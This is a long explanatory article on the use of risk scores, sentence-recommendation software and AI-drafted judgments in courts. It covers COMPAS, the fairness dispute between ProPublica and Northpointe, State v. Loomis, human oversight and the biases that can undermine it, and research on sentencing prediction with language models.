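# Predictive Sentencing and AI-Drafted Judgments: The Objections and the Human-Oversight Models

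## How judges sentence and give reasons, and where AI enters

Predictive sentencing is the use of statistical or AI output about an offender or past cases to help set a criminal sentence. An AI-drafted judgment is a judgment, or the reasons for one, whose first draft comes from an AI system, regardless of who later edits and signs it. Courts in several countries use one or the other, on the condition that a judge stays in control. Other judiciaries forbid one or both, even with a judge in control.

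### From the offence to the sentence

A judge sentences an offender within a range that the legislature has fixed, with a maximum for the offence and sometimes a minimum. The seriousness of the offence matters most within that range, and it depends on how much harm the offender caused and how far the offender is to blame for it. The judge then considers aggravating factors, which raise the penalty, and mitigating factors, which lower it. These concern both the offence and the offender, as Hobart Community Legal Service's *Purposes and Considerations of Sentencing* explains for the Australian state of Tasmania. For a burglar, breaking in at night while a family slept is an aggravating factor, and later returning the goods is a mitigating one.

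In England and Wales, judges follow written guidelines, and the process can look almost like arithmetic. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the starting point for a burglary of this kind is two years. The judge raises it to two and a half because a family was asleep in the house, then lowers it to two years and three months because the goods were returned. An offender who pleads guilty at the first opportunity normally gets a third off, which leaves eighteen months. Australian judges instead weigh everything together and arrive at one figure, without keeping a running total. With either method, two careful judges can reach different sentences on the same facts, which is much of the appeal of software that compares past sentences.

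The sentencing steps serve broader aims. The Scottish Sentencing Council's *Principles and purposes of sentencing in Scotland and other jurisdictions* lists the usual ones: retribution, deterrence (of the offender and others), rehabilitation, incapacitation (protecting the public by restraining the offender), and reparation. English law has a similar list. Under the part of the Sentencing Act 2020 headed *Provisions applying to sentencing courts generally*, a court sentencing an adult must have regard to punishment, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, the protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the offence.

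Parliament did not rank these aims. They may conflict in a given case, and the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* points out that the Act does not indicate when one should matter more than another, so the judge chooses. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth, whom the Scottish Sentencing Council quotes, objects that a judge with this freedom is making policy rather than responding to an unusual set of facts. His objection also applies to software. A court that brings a prediction of reoffending into every sentencing hearing gives extra weight to the aims for which that prediction is relevant, whether or not anyone intends it.

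Predicting whether an offender will reoffend is clearly relevant to public protection. If an offender is likely to commit more crimes, a year in prison prevents more of them than it would for someone who was going to stop anyway. Prediction also has some bearing on rehabilitation, since a court may want to reserve close supervision for the people most likely to reoffend, but it doesn't show which programme would help them. The link to deterrence is weaker. To deter this particular offender, the judge needs to know whether a heavier penalty would change his behaviour, and a high likelihood of reoffending may only reflect that earlier penalties did not. His likelihood of reoffending hardly matters for deterring other people. Reparation depends on what the victim lost rather than on what the offender might do next.

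Retribution rests on the belief that offenders deserve punishment for what they have done, so a forecast that a burglar will reoffend does not change what he deserves for the burglary. In New South Wales, according to the law firm Armstrong Legal's *Sentencing purposes*, the punishment should neither exceed nor fall short of the gravity of the crime.

The same fact can raise an offender's estimated risk of reoffending but support a lighter sentence. Suppose a man of 19 and a man of 45 commit a burglary together. Young offenders reoffend more often, so a statistical estimate will tend to be higher for the younger man. Yet many courts treat youth as mitigating, because immaturity lessens blame. Many systems also treat earlier convictions as an aggravating factor, so a judge who then adds an estimate calculated from those convictions may count them twice.

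None of this makes prediction illegitimate. A judge who worries about public safety is already predicting, usually by impression, and a statistical estimate may well be better. The difficulty is limiting how much the prediction affects the sentence. The judge announces a single figure, such as eighteen months for a burglary, and unless the judge explains it, nobody can tell how much is punishment for that burglary and how much is meant to prevent another.

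### What reasons are for

Lawyers call the part of a judgment that explains how the facts and the law lead to the result "the reasons". The losing party reads them to learn why it lost, such as which witness the judge disbelieved or which argument failed. A higher court reads them to look for errors, such as applying the wrong legal test or forgetting a mitigating fact.

Giving reasons also makes judges test their conclusions. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they leaned towards one result, tried to justify it on paper, found that they couldn't, and had to reconsider.

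AI drafting affects some purposes of giving reasons more than others. A clear and accurate text can inform the losing party whoever wrote the first draft. Appeals are more vulnerable. If a judge decided on a hunch and software supplied a respectable argument afterwards, the higher court examines an argument that played no part in the decision. The self-test is the most vulnerable, because a judge whose software can generate fluent reasons for either outcome in seconds will rarely find that an opinion can't be written.

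A decent reply to this worry is that many judges already do not write their own first drafts. Law clerks write them in many American courts, and in routine cases a judge may reuse an earlier judgment and change the names and sums. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, quotes an IBM account of judges who "repeatedly write almost identical judgments". IBM sells AI systems, so its account calls for some caution, but Isabela Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge and accepts the description. Writing out the reasons again for the five-hundredth claim over a delayed flight tests very little. A prison sentence is different, so the strength of the objection to AI drafting probably depends a good deal on the kind of case.

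### Three kinds of system

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, based on recorded facts such as age and criminal record. For example, a court officer enters into a program that the defendant is 23 and has three convictions, the first at 16. The program applies a formula that its developers fitted to the histories of past offenders, and returns a score of 7 out of 10. The judge has that score in the file at the sentencing hearing.

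A sentence recommendation is a proposed penalty or range that software derives from sentences in earlier cases. In a drug case, a clerk might enter the weight of the drugs, the plea and the defendant's record, and get back "ten months". Courts in Malaysia have used software of this type. A risk score forecasts what the offender will do, while a sentence recommendation is closer to a forecast of what other judges would do. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers produced before sentencing. Sentence recommendations can make sentencing more consistent, but they can also repeat any faults in the earlier sentences.

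To draft a judgment with AI, the judge or a clerk gives the system the case file. The system returns a prose draft that covers the facts, the parties' arguments and the law, and it may also propose a result. A court in Shenzhen, China, drafts judgments this way.

Ferrari and colleagues distinguish predictive AI, which finds patterns in historical data and projects them forward, from generative AI, which produces new content. Risk scores and traditional sentence recommendations use predictive AI, which performs poorly on cases unlike any in its data. Drafting now mostly uses generative AI. Some products do both. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), a survey by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), describes a Bulgarian tool that predicts case outcomes and drafts judicial acts, using case law selected by senior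 judges.

CEPEJ's survey lists 176 digital tools for courts, most of them European, including 51 added in 2025. CEPEJ classed 33 of those 51 as decision support, a broad category that includes both summarising documents and calculating scales for sentencing. It had received no reports of decisions made by a machine entirely without human supervision. The newer entries are mainly for legal research and drafting with large language models.

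A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions. It builds an answer piece by piece, selecting each piece from the likely continuations, usually with some randomness. Ferrari and colleagues stress that the same instruction can therefore produce different texts on different occasions. This is a concern in court, where like cases are supposed to be treated alike.

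Another consequence is hallucination, which is plausible but false AI output. The standard example is a precedent that no court decided, cited with a believable name, court and year. An LLM generates invented and real citations in the same way, and they look alike. Developers can reduce the problem by connecting the model to a database of real cases, but the model can still cite a real case for a point the case does not support, so somebody has to look it up and read it.

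### The judge in control

That somebody is normally the judge. Human oversight, as courts use the term, means that a judge can examine, change or reject the system's output and is responsible for the result. An override is a judge's departure from the system's recommendation. Most defences of court AI rely on the power to override, but psychology offers two reasons to doubt that it is enough.

Anchoring is the tendency of a number or proposal seen first to pull later judgments toward it. For example, a judge who would have given twelve months sees a recommendation of twenty-four and settles on eighteen. The court's statistics count this as an override, and so as evidence of independence, even though the recommendation added six months to the sentence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a judge signs a draft without looking up the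 precedents in it. More diligence would prevent automation bias but not necessarily anchoring, which can affect even a judge who has read every page of the file, so it matters whether the judge decides before or after seeing the software's output.

How often either happens in working courts is hard to establish. Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in British civil, family and administrative justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. British policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a British system in use that had examined whether the oversight works.

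Judiciaries have taken very different positions on AI. In India, the Gujarat High Court forbids using it to decide cases or draft judgments. England and Wales allow judges to use AI on their own responsibility. Judges there have had Microsoft's Copilot assistant since April 2025, Sargeant reports, and that September a tax tribunal judge became the first to confirm its use in a reported decision, for summarising the parties' documents. China's court administration promotes AI, and Ferrari and colleagues describe a national programme whose software finds similar cases and drafts judgments. Brazil's courts build their own generative systems, but its national rules prohibit predicting reoffending from personality traits. The United States has no single policy, and its courts have been more cautious than those of Brazil or China, partly because of early experience with risk scores.

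### The pressure of the backlog

The usual argument for adopting AI in courts is delay. The Crown Court, which handles the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). Brazil had 75.5 million pending cases of all kinds at the end of 2025, more than one for every three inhabitants, according to Estado de Minas' *Judiciário tem 75,5 milhões de processos pendentes* (2026). Edson Fachin, who presides over both Brazil's Supreme Court and the council that administers its judiciary, cited the 75 million in June 2026 when defending court AI. He expects the technology to help identify abuses of procedure and not to replace judges, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário e cita 75 milhões de processos* (2026).

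A backlog is a good argument for AI drafting only where writing delays cases. In Brazil it plausibly does, at least in part. The average judge there closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day by Ferrari and colleagues' calculation. But more than a fifth of the pending cases in Estado de Minas' figures were suspended or in provisional storage, and faster drafting would not help those. Some were waiting for a higher court to rule or for the police to catch a convicted fugitive.

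The Crown Court is a worse fit because juries decide guilt there and give no written reasons. A quarter of its trials in 2025 were also "ineffective" by the Ministry of Justice's count, meaning that they did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date. India now has more than 58 million pending cases and too few judges. Mohanty (2026), in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, quotes the retired High Court judge S R Singh, who blames slow appointments, saying that the process of filling a post starts only after its holder retires and can take from one to nearly three years.

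## Risk scores: predicting who will reoffend

*Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (Ugwudike, 2025) recounts how the American sociologist Ernest Burgess searched parole records in 1928 for facts associated with success or failure after release. Parole authorities were using the method by the 1930s. *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019) dates sentencing judges' use of risk scores to Virginia in 1994. Courts adopted the scores for reasons other than saving time, including the hope of keeping low-risk offenders out of prison, where mixing with higher-risk prisoners may make them more likely to reoffend.

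### From recorded facts to a label

The defendant described earlier is 23 and has three convictions, the first at 16. An invented formula might give 2 points for being under 25, 1 point for each earlier conviction (up to 6 points), and 2 points for a first conviction before 18. He would score 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 out of 10. The judge would read "high risk" if the agency that runs the tool set the cutoff for "high" at 7, but "medium risk" if it set the cutoff at 8.

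Developers usually get the points from old records. They take several thousand past offenders, note which of them the police arrested again within a fixed period, often two years, and calculate how strongly each recorded fact went with a new arrest. The standard method is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of reoffending, each x is a recorded fact such as the number of convictions, each b is the weight that best fits the old records, and a is a constant. Some developers then round the weights so that an officer can add them up by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool with nine factors, seems to have got its points this way, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges.

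COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, is the best-known American tool. It uses 137 questions, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016). Defendants answer some, and staff answer the rest from criminal records. The judge sees a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Each score ranks the defendant within a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. COMPAS was still widely used in California, Wisconsin and Florida in March 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), a country profile of AI in criminal justice.

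Virginia uses its instrument more narrowly. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* explains that officials complete it only for people whose main offence is a drug or property crime, to determine whether they are eligible for an alternative to the usual sentence. An offender whose total score is low enough gets a recommendation for diversion, meaning a penalty other than prison or jail. The commission publishes the form, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score.

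In England and Wales, scores reach the judge through the pre-sentence report, which a probation officer writes. *Pre-Sentence Reports* (Robinson and Wolcke, 2025) calls this report the most important source of information about the offender. The officer uses the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines age, sex and criminal history with facts about housing, work, relationships, drug and alcohol use, and attitudes. The officer starts with calculated scores, considers other risks and protective factors, and then places the offender at low, medium, high or very high risk of serious harm, according to the CSA Centre's *What information does the Probation Service hold that may be useful?* The label therefore mixes calculation with the officer's opinion, and a judge who reads "high" can't tell how much each contributed.

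Nearly all of these tools are simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working system built on advanced machine learning, a program at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results of many decision trees. Donohue also classes COMPAS as machine learning, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Whether a weighted sum counts as AI depends partly on the definition. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) acknowledge the dispute in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* and include risk tools because these tools infer future outcomes from past data.

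More complex methods might not improve predictions much. They work best with rich data such as images or speech, whereas a risk tool uses a short list of facts. In a 2014 study, Zhang and colleagues found that sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. If simple models are enough, keeping the weights secret is a commercial choice, since the mathematics is not too complicated to publish.

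### How well the scores predict

The percentage of correct predictions can mislead. If only 5% of a group will reoffend, a tool that labels everybody "low risk" is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. With an AUC of 0.70, the person who did not reoffend has the higher score in about three out of ten such pairs.

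In the main review of sentencing tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs ranging from 0.42, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.82 across nine tools. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably contributed a lot to the extremes. Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. In an older analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries, the average AUC was 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences.

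COMPAS falls within these ranges. The news organisation ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), matched scores from Broward County, Florida, to later criminal records and got about 0.64 on a closely related measure. Northpointe's own study had reported 0.68. Both figures fall short of the 0.70 that Northpointe cites as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. Still, people with high scores in ProPublica's data reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with low scores. This makes the scores useful for choosing a large group of people on probation to supervise closely, but much less useful for deciding what to do with any one person.

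The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. If every estimated probability were doubled, from 10% to 20% and from 30% to 60%, the AUC would stay the same, but a judge reading the new figures would think everyone twice as dangerous. The doubling would spoil the tool's calibration. A tool is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% reoffend. Judges need good calibration more than a good ranking, because they sentence one person at a time and have to know what each figure means. Yet Fazel and colleagues found that very few studies report calibration. The British government's *Revalidation* of the English tools is an exception, and covers both calibration and ranking.

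In Broward County, COMPAS was badly calibrated between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of the men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for crime

"Reoffended" in those figures means that the police made a new arrest. Most studies use new arrests or convictions because there is no complete record of the crimes people commit. ProPublica counted any new offence that led to a jail booking, including minor ones, but left out traffic tickets. A judge who reads "high risk of reoffending" may imagine more serious crimes. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, and ProPublica found that only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime were charged with one over the next two years.

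Arrests also depend on where the police are. Suppose courts release 100 offenders into each of two districts, and 40 in each commit another crime. In the heavily patrolled district the police catch 20 of the 40, and in the other they catch 10. The records show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%, though the true rate in both is 40%. A developer who fits a formula to these records will give weight to any fact that is more common in the heavily patrolled district, such as a string of earlier arrests. Testing won't expose the mistake, because the developer tests the formula against the same kind of record. Ugwudike makes this argument about race, citing research on biased arrests of Black people in Britain and the United States.

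Convictions screen out some mistaken arrests but miss even more crime than arrests do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because that measure does not depend on how many officers patrol a street. Those studies are useful for bail, where a missed court date is one of the judge's concerns, but they are little use in sentencing.

### Two meanings of a fair score

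Even if the records were perfect, a tool could still treat two groups unequally for arithmetic reasons. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 50% of A and 30% of B reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people the tool flags as high risk go on to reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
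| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

A person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get the "high risk" label as such a person in group B. No rule in the tool mentions the groups. The gap follows from a formula:

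share of non-reoffenders flagged = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × s

where r is the group's reoffending rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. For group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40, and for group B 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.17. If v and s are the same in both groups and r is not, the results must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches a reoffender.

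A court could require that the tool wrongly flag 17% of non-reoffenders in both groups. If it still caught 60% of reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 86 people in group A instead of 200. But 78% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so a judge would have to know a defendant's group to know how likely a "high risk" defendant was to reoffend.

In 2016, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica looked at Broward defendants whom COMPAS had scored before trial, and counted medium and high scores as flags. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe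 rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that the scores were equally predictive for both races. In ProPublica's figures, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct. In this sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. With rates that far apart, the formula shows that the tool can satisfy both sides only if it flags a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. It flagged a larger share (72% against 52%), which widened the gap in false positive rates.

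Which standard matters more depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they are given a place on a drug programme, a wrong flag wastes some money, and the main requirement can reasonably be that the label mean the same thing for everyone. If they are sent to prison, wrong flags harm people who would not have reoffended, and ProPublica's measure counts those people. Northpointe's defence also relies on arrest records. If some of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing rather than crime, equal reliability in predicting arrests does not mean equal reliability in predicting crime. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, so the Broward data can't show how much of the gap is unjust.

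Later research has not resolved the matter. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of pretrial tools and found the tools about equally valid across racial groups, though in three studies they predicted less accurately for defendants of colour. But as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, most such studies apply Northpointe's kind of test. The other kind might have produced a different result.

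### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing began in La Crosse County, Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. They dropped the more serious charges on terms that let the judge take them into account. The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart with high scores on all three risk measures, but cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still cited the scores. The judge ruled out probation, mentioning the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and told him "you're extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

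Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which he could not check because the formula was secret. He also said that COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence by comparing him with a group, and he objected that it took his sex into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). On secrecy, the court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, including a count of twelve earlier arrests, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. That reply is incomplete because checking the inputs will catch a miscounted arrest but won't reveal how many points the twelve arrests added or whether that number was justified. Loomis's expert witness had testified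 that the sentencing court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

On the group comparison, the court relied on the judge's freedom to weigh other facts. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. On the tool's use of sex, the court accepted that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. That argument might have been harder to win against a separate equal protection claim, which Loomis had not brought.

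The court did set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat them as the deciding factor on whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and warn the judge that:

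- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
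- COMPAS was designed for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to reconcile with the uses that the court approved. A judge may use a low score to divert an offender who would otherwise go to prison, but may not use a score to decide who goes to prison. If two offenders are on the borderline and the judge diverts the one who scored 3 but not the one who scored 8, the score has decided who goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is not obvious how a judge would tell whether they had considered a score or relied on it.

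Loomis lost partly because the trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court concluded that the scores had carried little or no weight. A judge's own account is weak evidence of this, because people affected by anchoring generally don't notice it.

Critics find the warnings inadequate. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She also complained that her own court did not understand COMPAS. It had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, after refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A judge warned that some studies have raised questions about race still cannot work out whether to treat a score of 8 as a 6. Better information about accuracy would not address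 Donohue's main worry, that a precise-looking score anchors judges to incapacitation alone.

The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. A year later, Canada's Supreme Court ruled in a case about prison and parole decisions. According to Ugwudike, it agreed with Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, that the tools used on him did not consider cultural factors relevant to Indigenous communities.

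### Punishment for a group's record

Loomis's complaint about group data also applies to tools other than COMPAS, and many people share it. Ugwudike argues that a score shows that some people with a certain profile may reoffend, but not that a particular defendant is one of them. Northpointe concedes in its own guide for practitioners that risk assessment is "not about prediction at the individual level".

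Donohue's reply to this objection is that judges generalise too. A judge who refuses probation because the offender broke its terms twice before is relying on a belief about people who break probation, drawn from perhaps a few hundred remembered cases. Any forecast about one person depends on experience with other people. If that makes a forecast unfair, judges would have to stop making predictions altogether, with or without statistics.

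The judge does have one advantage, which is access to facts that the tool doesn't record. A burglar may have lost the use of his legs since his last offence. COMPAS would count his arrests as before, while any sensible judge would see that he can no longer climb into houses. This is a good reason to let judges depart from a score, but it doesn't show that scores are unfair to the many offenders without such a fact in their favour.

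The objection is much stronger as a claim about what offenders deserve. Earlier convictions are at least for things the offender did, but a score can also rise because of facts that are not crimes, such as being 22, male and out of work. ProPublica calculated that defendants under 25 in Broward County were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high COMPAS score, after allowing for earlier crimes, sex, race and later reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Loomis's expert compared COMPAS to car insurance. Young drivers pay for other young drivers' accidents, and most people tolerate that, but a prison sentence, unlike a premium, carries blame.

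One response is to use scores only to reduce punishment, as Virginia's diversion scheme aims to do. If the judge looks at the score only after fixing the sentence that the crime deserves, nobody gets more than he deserves because of his age. This is less unfair, but the 45-year-old burglar may still go home while the 19-year-old goes to prison, and the younger man can fairly say that his age put him there. In 2010, Indiana's Supreme Court instead allowed scores to shape how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length. That seems easier to defend, because a judge choosing between drug treatment and weekly reporting has to predict something, and a mistake does the offender less harm. Some judiciaries consider these limits insufficient, and Brazil's prohibits some such predictions outright.

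### Machine against judge

Even a mediocre tool might be worth having if judges predict worse, but comparing the two is difficult for two reasons. Researchers see outcomes only for the people judges release, so they can't tell whether those jailed would have offended if free. A judge may also jail someone for reasons unrelated to risk, in which case researchers can infer little from the decision about the judge's prediction. The second problem is worst in sentencing, where retribution always plays a part, so most of the good studies concern bail.

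In a well-known study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on American bail cases, in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Because the court assigned cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use outcomes for people whom lenient judges released to estimate what people whom strict judges jailed would have done if released. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

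In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But "crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, and the model was far more sophisticated than the points-based tools that courts use.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) tested one of those tools, the Public Safety Assessment, also in bail cases. Its recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, and its cash bail recommendations were harsher than necessary. Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed Kleinberg and colleagues' data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with a model's was clearly better where those mistakes occurred,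 but replacing every decision was not clearly better.

Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online who had no legal training. Participants read short descriptions of Broward defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They earned a dollar, plus five more if they were right over 60% of the time. They were right about 62% of the time and COMPAS about 65%, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, and both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. COMPAS was only slightly more accurate than untrained people, but the study probably overstates how well people predict reoffending in practice. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges almost never do, and people did considerably worse in later experiments without that feedback. Participants also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a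 judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

There is less evidence on sentencing itself. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Fewer offenders would have gone to prison or jail, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The researchers had to assume that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. If Virginia's judges were good at spotting dangerous people whom the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation found.

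## Systems that recommend a sentence from past cases

Developers usually test software that recommends sentences by checking whether it reproduces the sentences judges gave. No later event can prove that ten months was the right sentence, whereas a risk score can be checked against later arrest records, however imperfect those are. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, a dissertation proposing such a system for New Zealand, Mohd Nizam (2021) accepts agreement with past judges as the definition of accuracy because nobody has settled on a better one. Under that definition, software that matched every past sentence would count as fully accurate even if those sentences were too harsh.

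### From past judgments to a number

Developers first turn each past judgment into a row of data containing the sentence and whichever facts they chose to record, such as the plea or the weight of the drugs. The software can then find the past cases most like the new one and report the average or range of their sentences. Alternatively, developers can fit a formula to all the cases, much as they do for a risk score, except that this formula predicts the length of the sentence.

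Suppose a woman with one earlier conviction pleads guilty to possessing 0.05 grams of methamphetamine. A clerk enters these facts, and the software finds five past cases with the same plea and number of convictions (all invented):

| Past case | Weight | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 g | 8 months |
| B | 0.04 g | 9 months |
| C | 0.05 g | 10 months |
| D | 0.06 g | 11 months |
| E | 0.08 g | 12 months |

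The average is ten months. A straight line fitted through the five cases gives 9.8 months for 0.05 grams, so both methods lead to a recommendation of about ten months.

But the woman started drug treatment after her arrest and has not used drugs for six months. Many judges would reduce her sentence for that, but the software has no field for it. The offender in case A got only eight months because he was also in treatment, but his row doesn't show this, so the software attributes his lighter sentence to the smaller weight. A judge who saw only "ten months" would not know that the judgment in case A was a useful precedent.

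Adding fields helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no fields produce 1,024 possible combinations, so a database of 1,000 cases would have no exact match for many new offenders. The developers must then decide which differences matter most, such as whether a case with the same drug weight but an extra conviction is closer than one with the same record but twice the weight. This is a question about sentencing policy, and the developers' answer affects every recommendation.

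A fitted formula works better with sparse data because every case helps to estimate the effect of each fact. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) combines a formula that follows Chinese sentencing guidelines for intentional injury with a neural network that captures influences the guidelines don't list. Those influences may include both sensible considerations and prejudices, and a good fit to past sentences doesn't show which are which.

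### Language models that look up the rules

An LLM can read a description of the whole case, so the woman's treatment would not need its own field. The model still needs the sentencing rules, which may be scattered across many documents. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a man in China's Hunan province who cheated someone out of 50,000 yuan, then confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness. Chinese law allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Hunan's rules count 50,000 yuan as huge. An older system that searched mainly statutes and past cases missed the local threshold and recommended one to two years, but the court had imposed three years.

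Chen and colleagues' system first lists the facts that bear on the sentence. Some are easy to establish, such as the sum taken, and others require judgment, such as whether a theft happened in a public place. To find a rule, the model issues a search request that specifies the type of source. It can search statutes, legal books, more than 10 million criminal judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines. The system adds the top three results to the model's working text, and the model continues reasoning until it gives an exact term. In the Hunan case, it found the local threshold, started from the three-to-ten-year range and reduced the sentence to three years because of the confession and the victim's forgiveness.

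The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which outputs that earn a higher reward become more likely. The reward was:

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

O is 1 if the predicted term falls in the same band as the actual sentence and 0 otherwise. P is a grade between 0 and 1 that a second LLM gives to the list of relevant facts. Without P, a model that reached the right band through bad reasoning would still get a full score.

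The system chose among ten sentence bands, from six months or less to more than ten years. It picked the right one in 46.2% of test cases from one collection of Chinese judgments and 44.3% from another. No other method the researchers tested did better, but the margin was sometimes small. A simple word-frequency classifier built on a 1995 technique got 42.1% on the first collection but 33.2% on the second, which the researchers had kept out of training. Searching and reasoning may therefore help most on unfamiliar cases.

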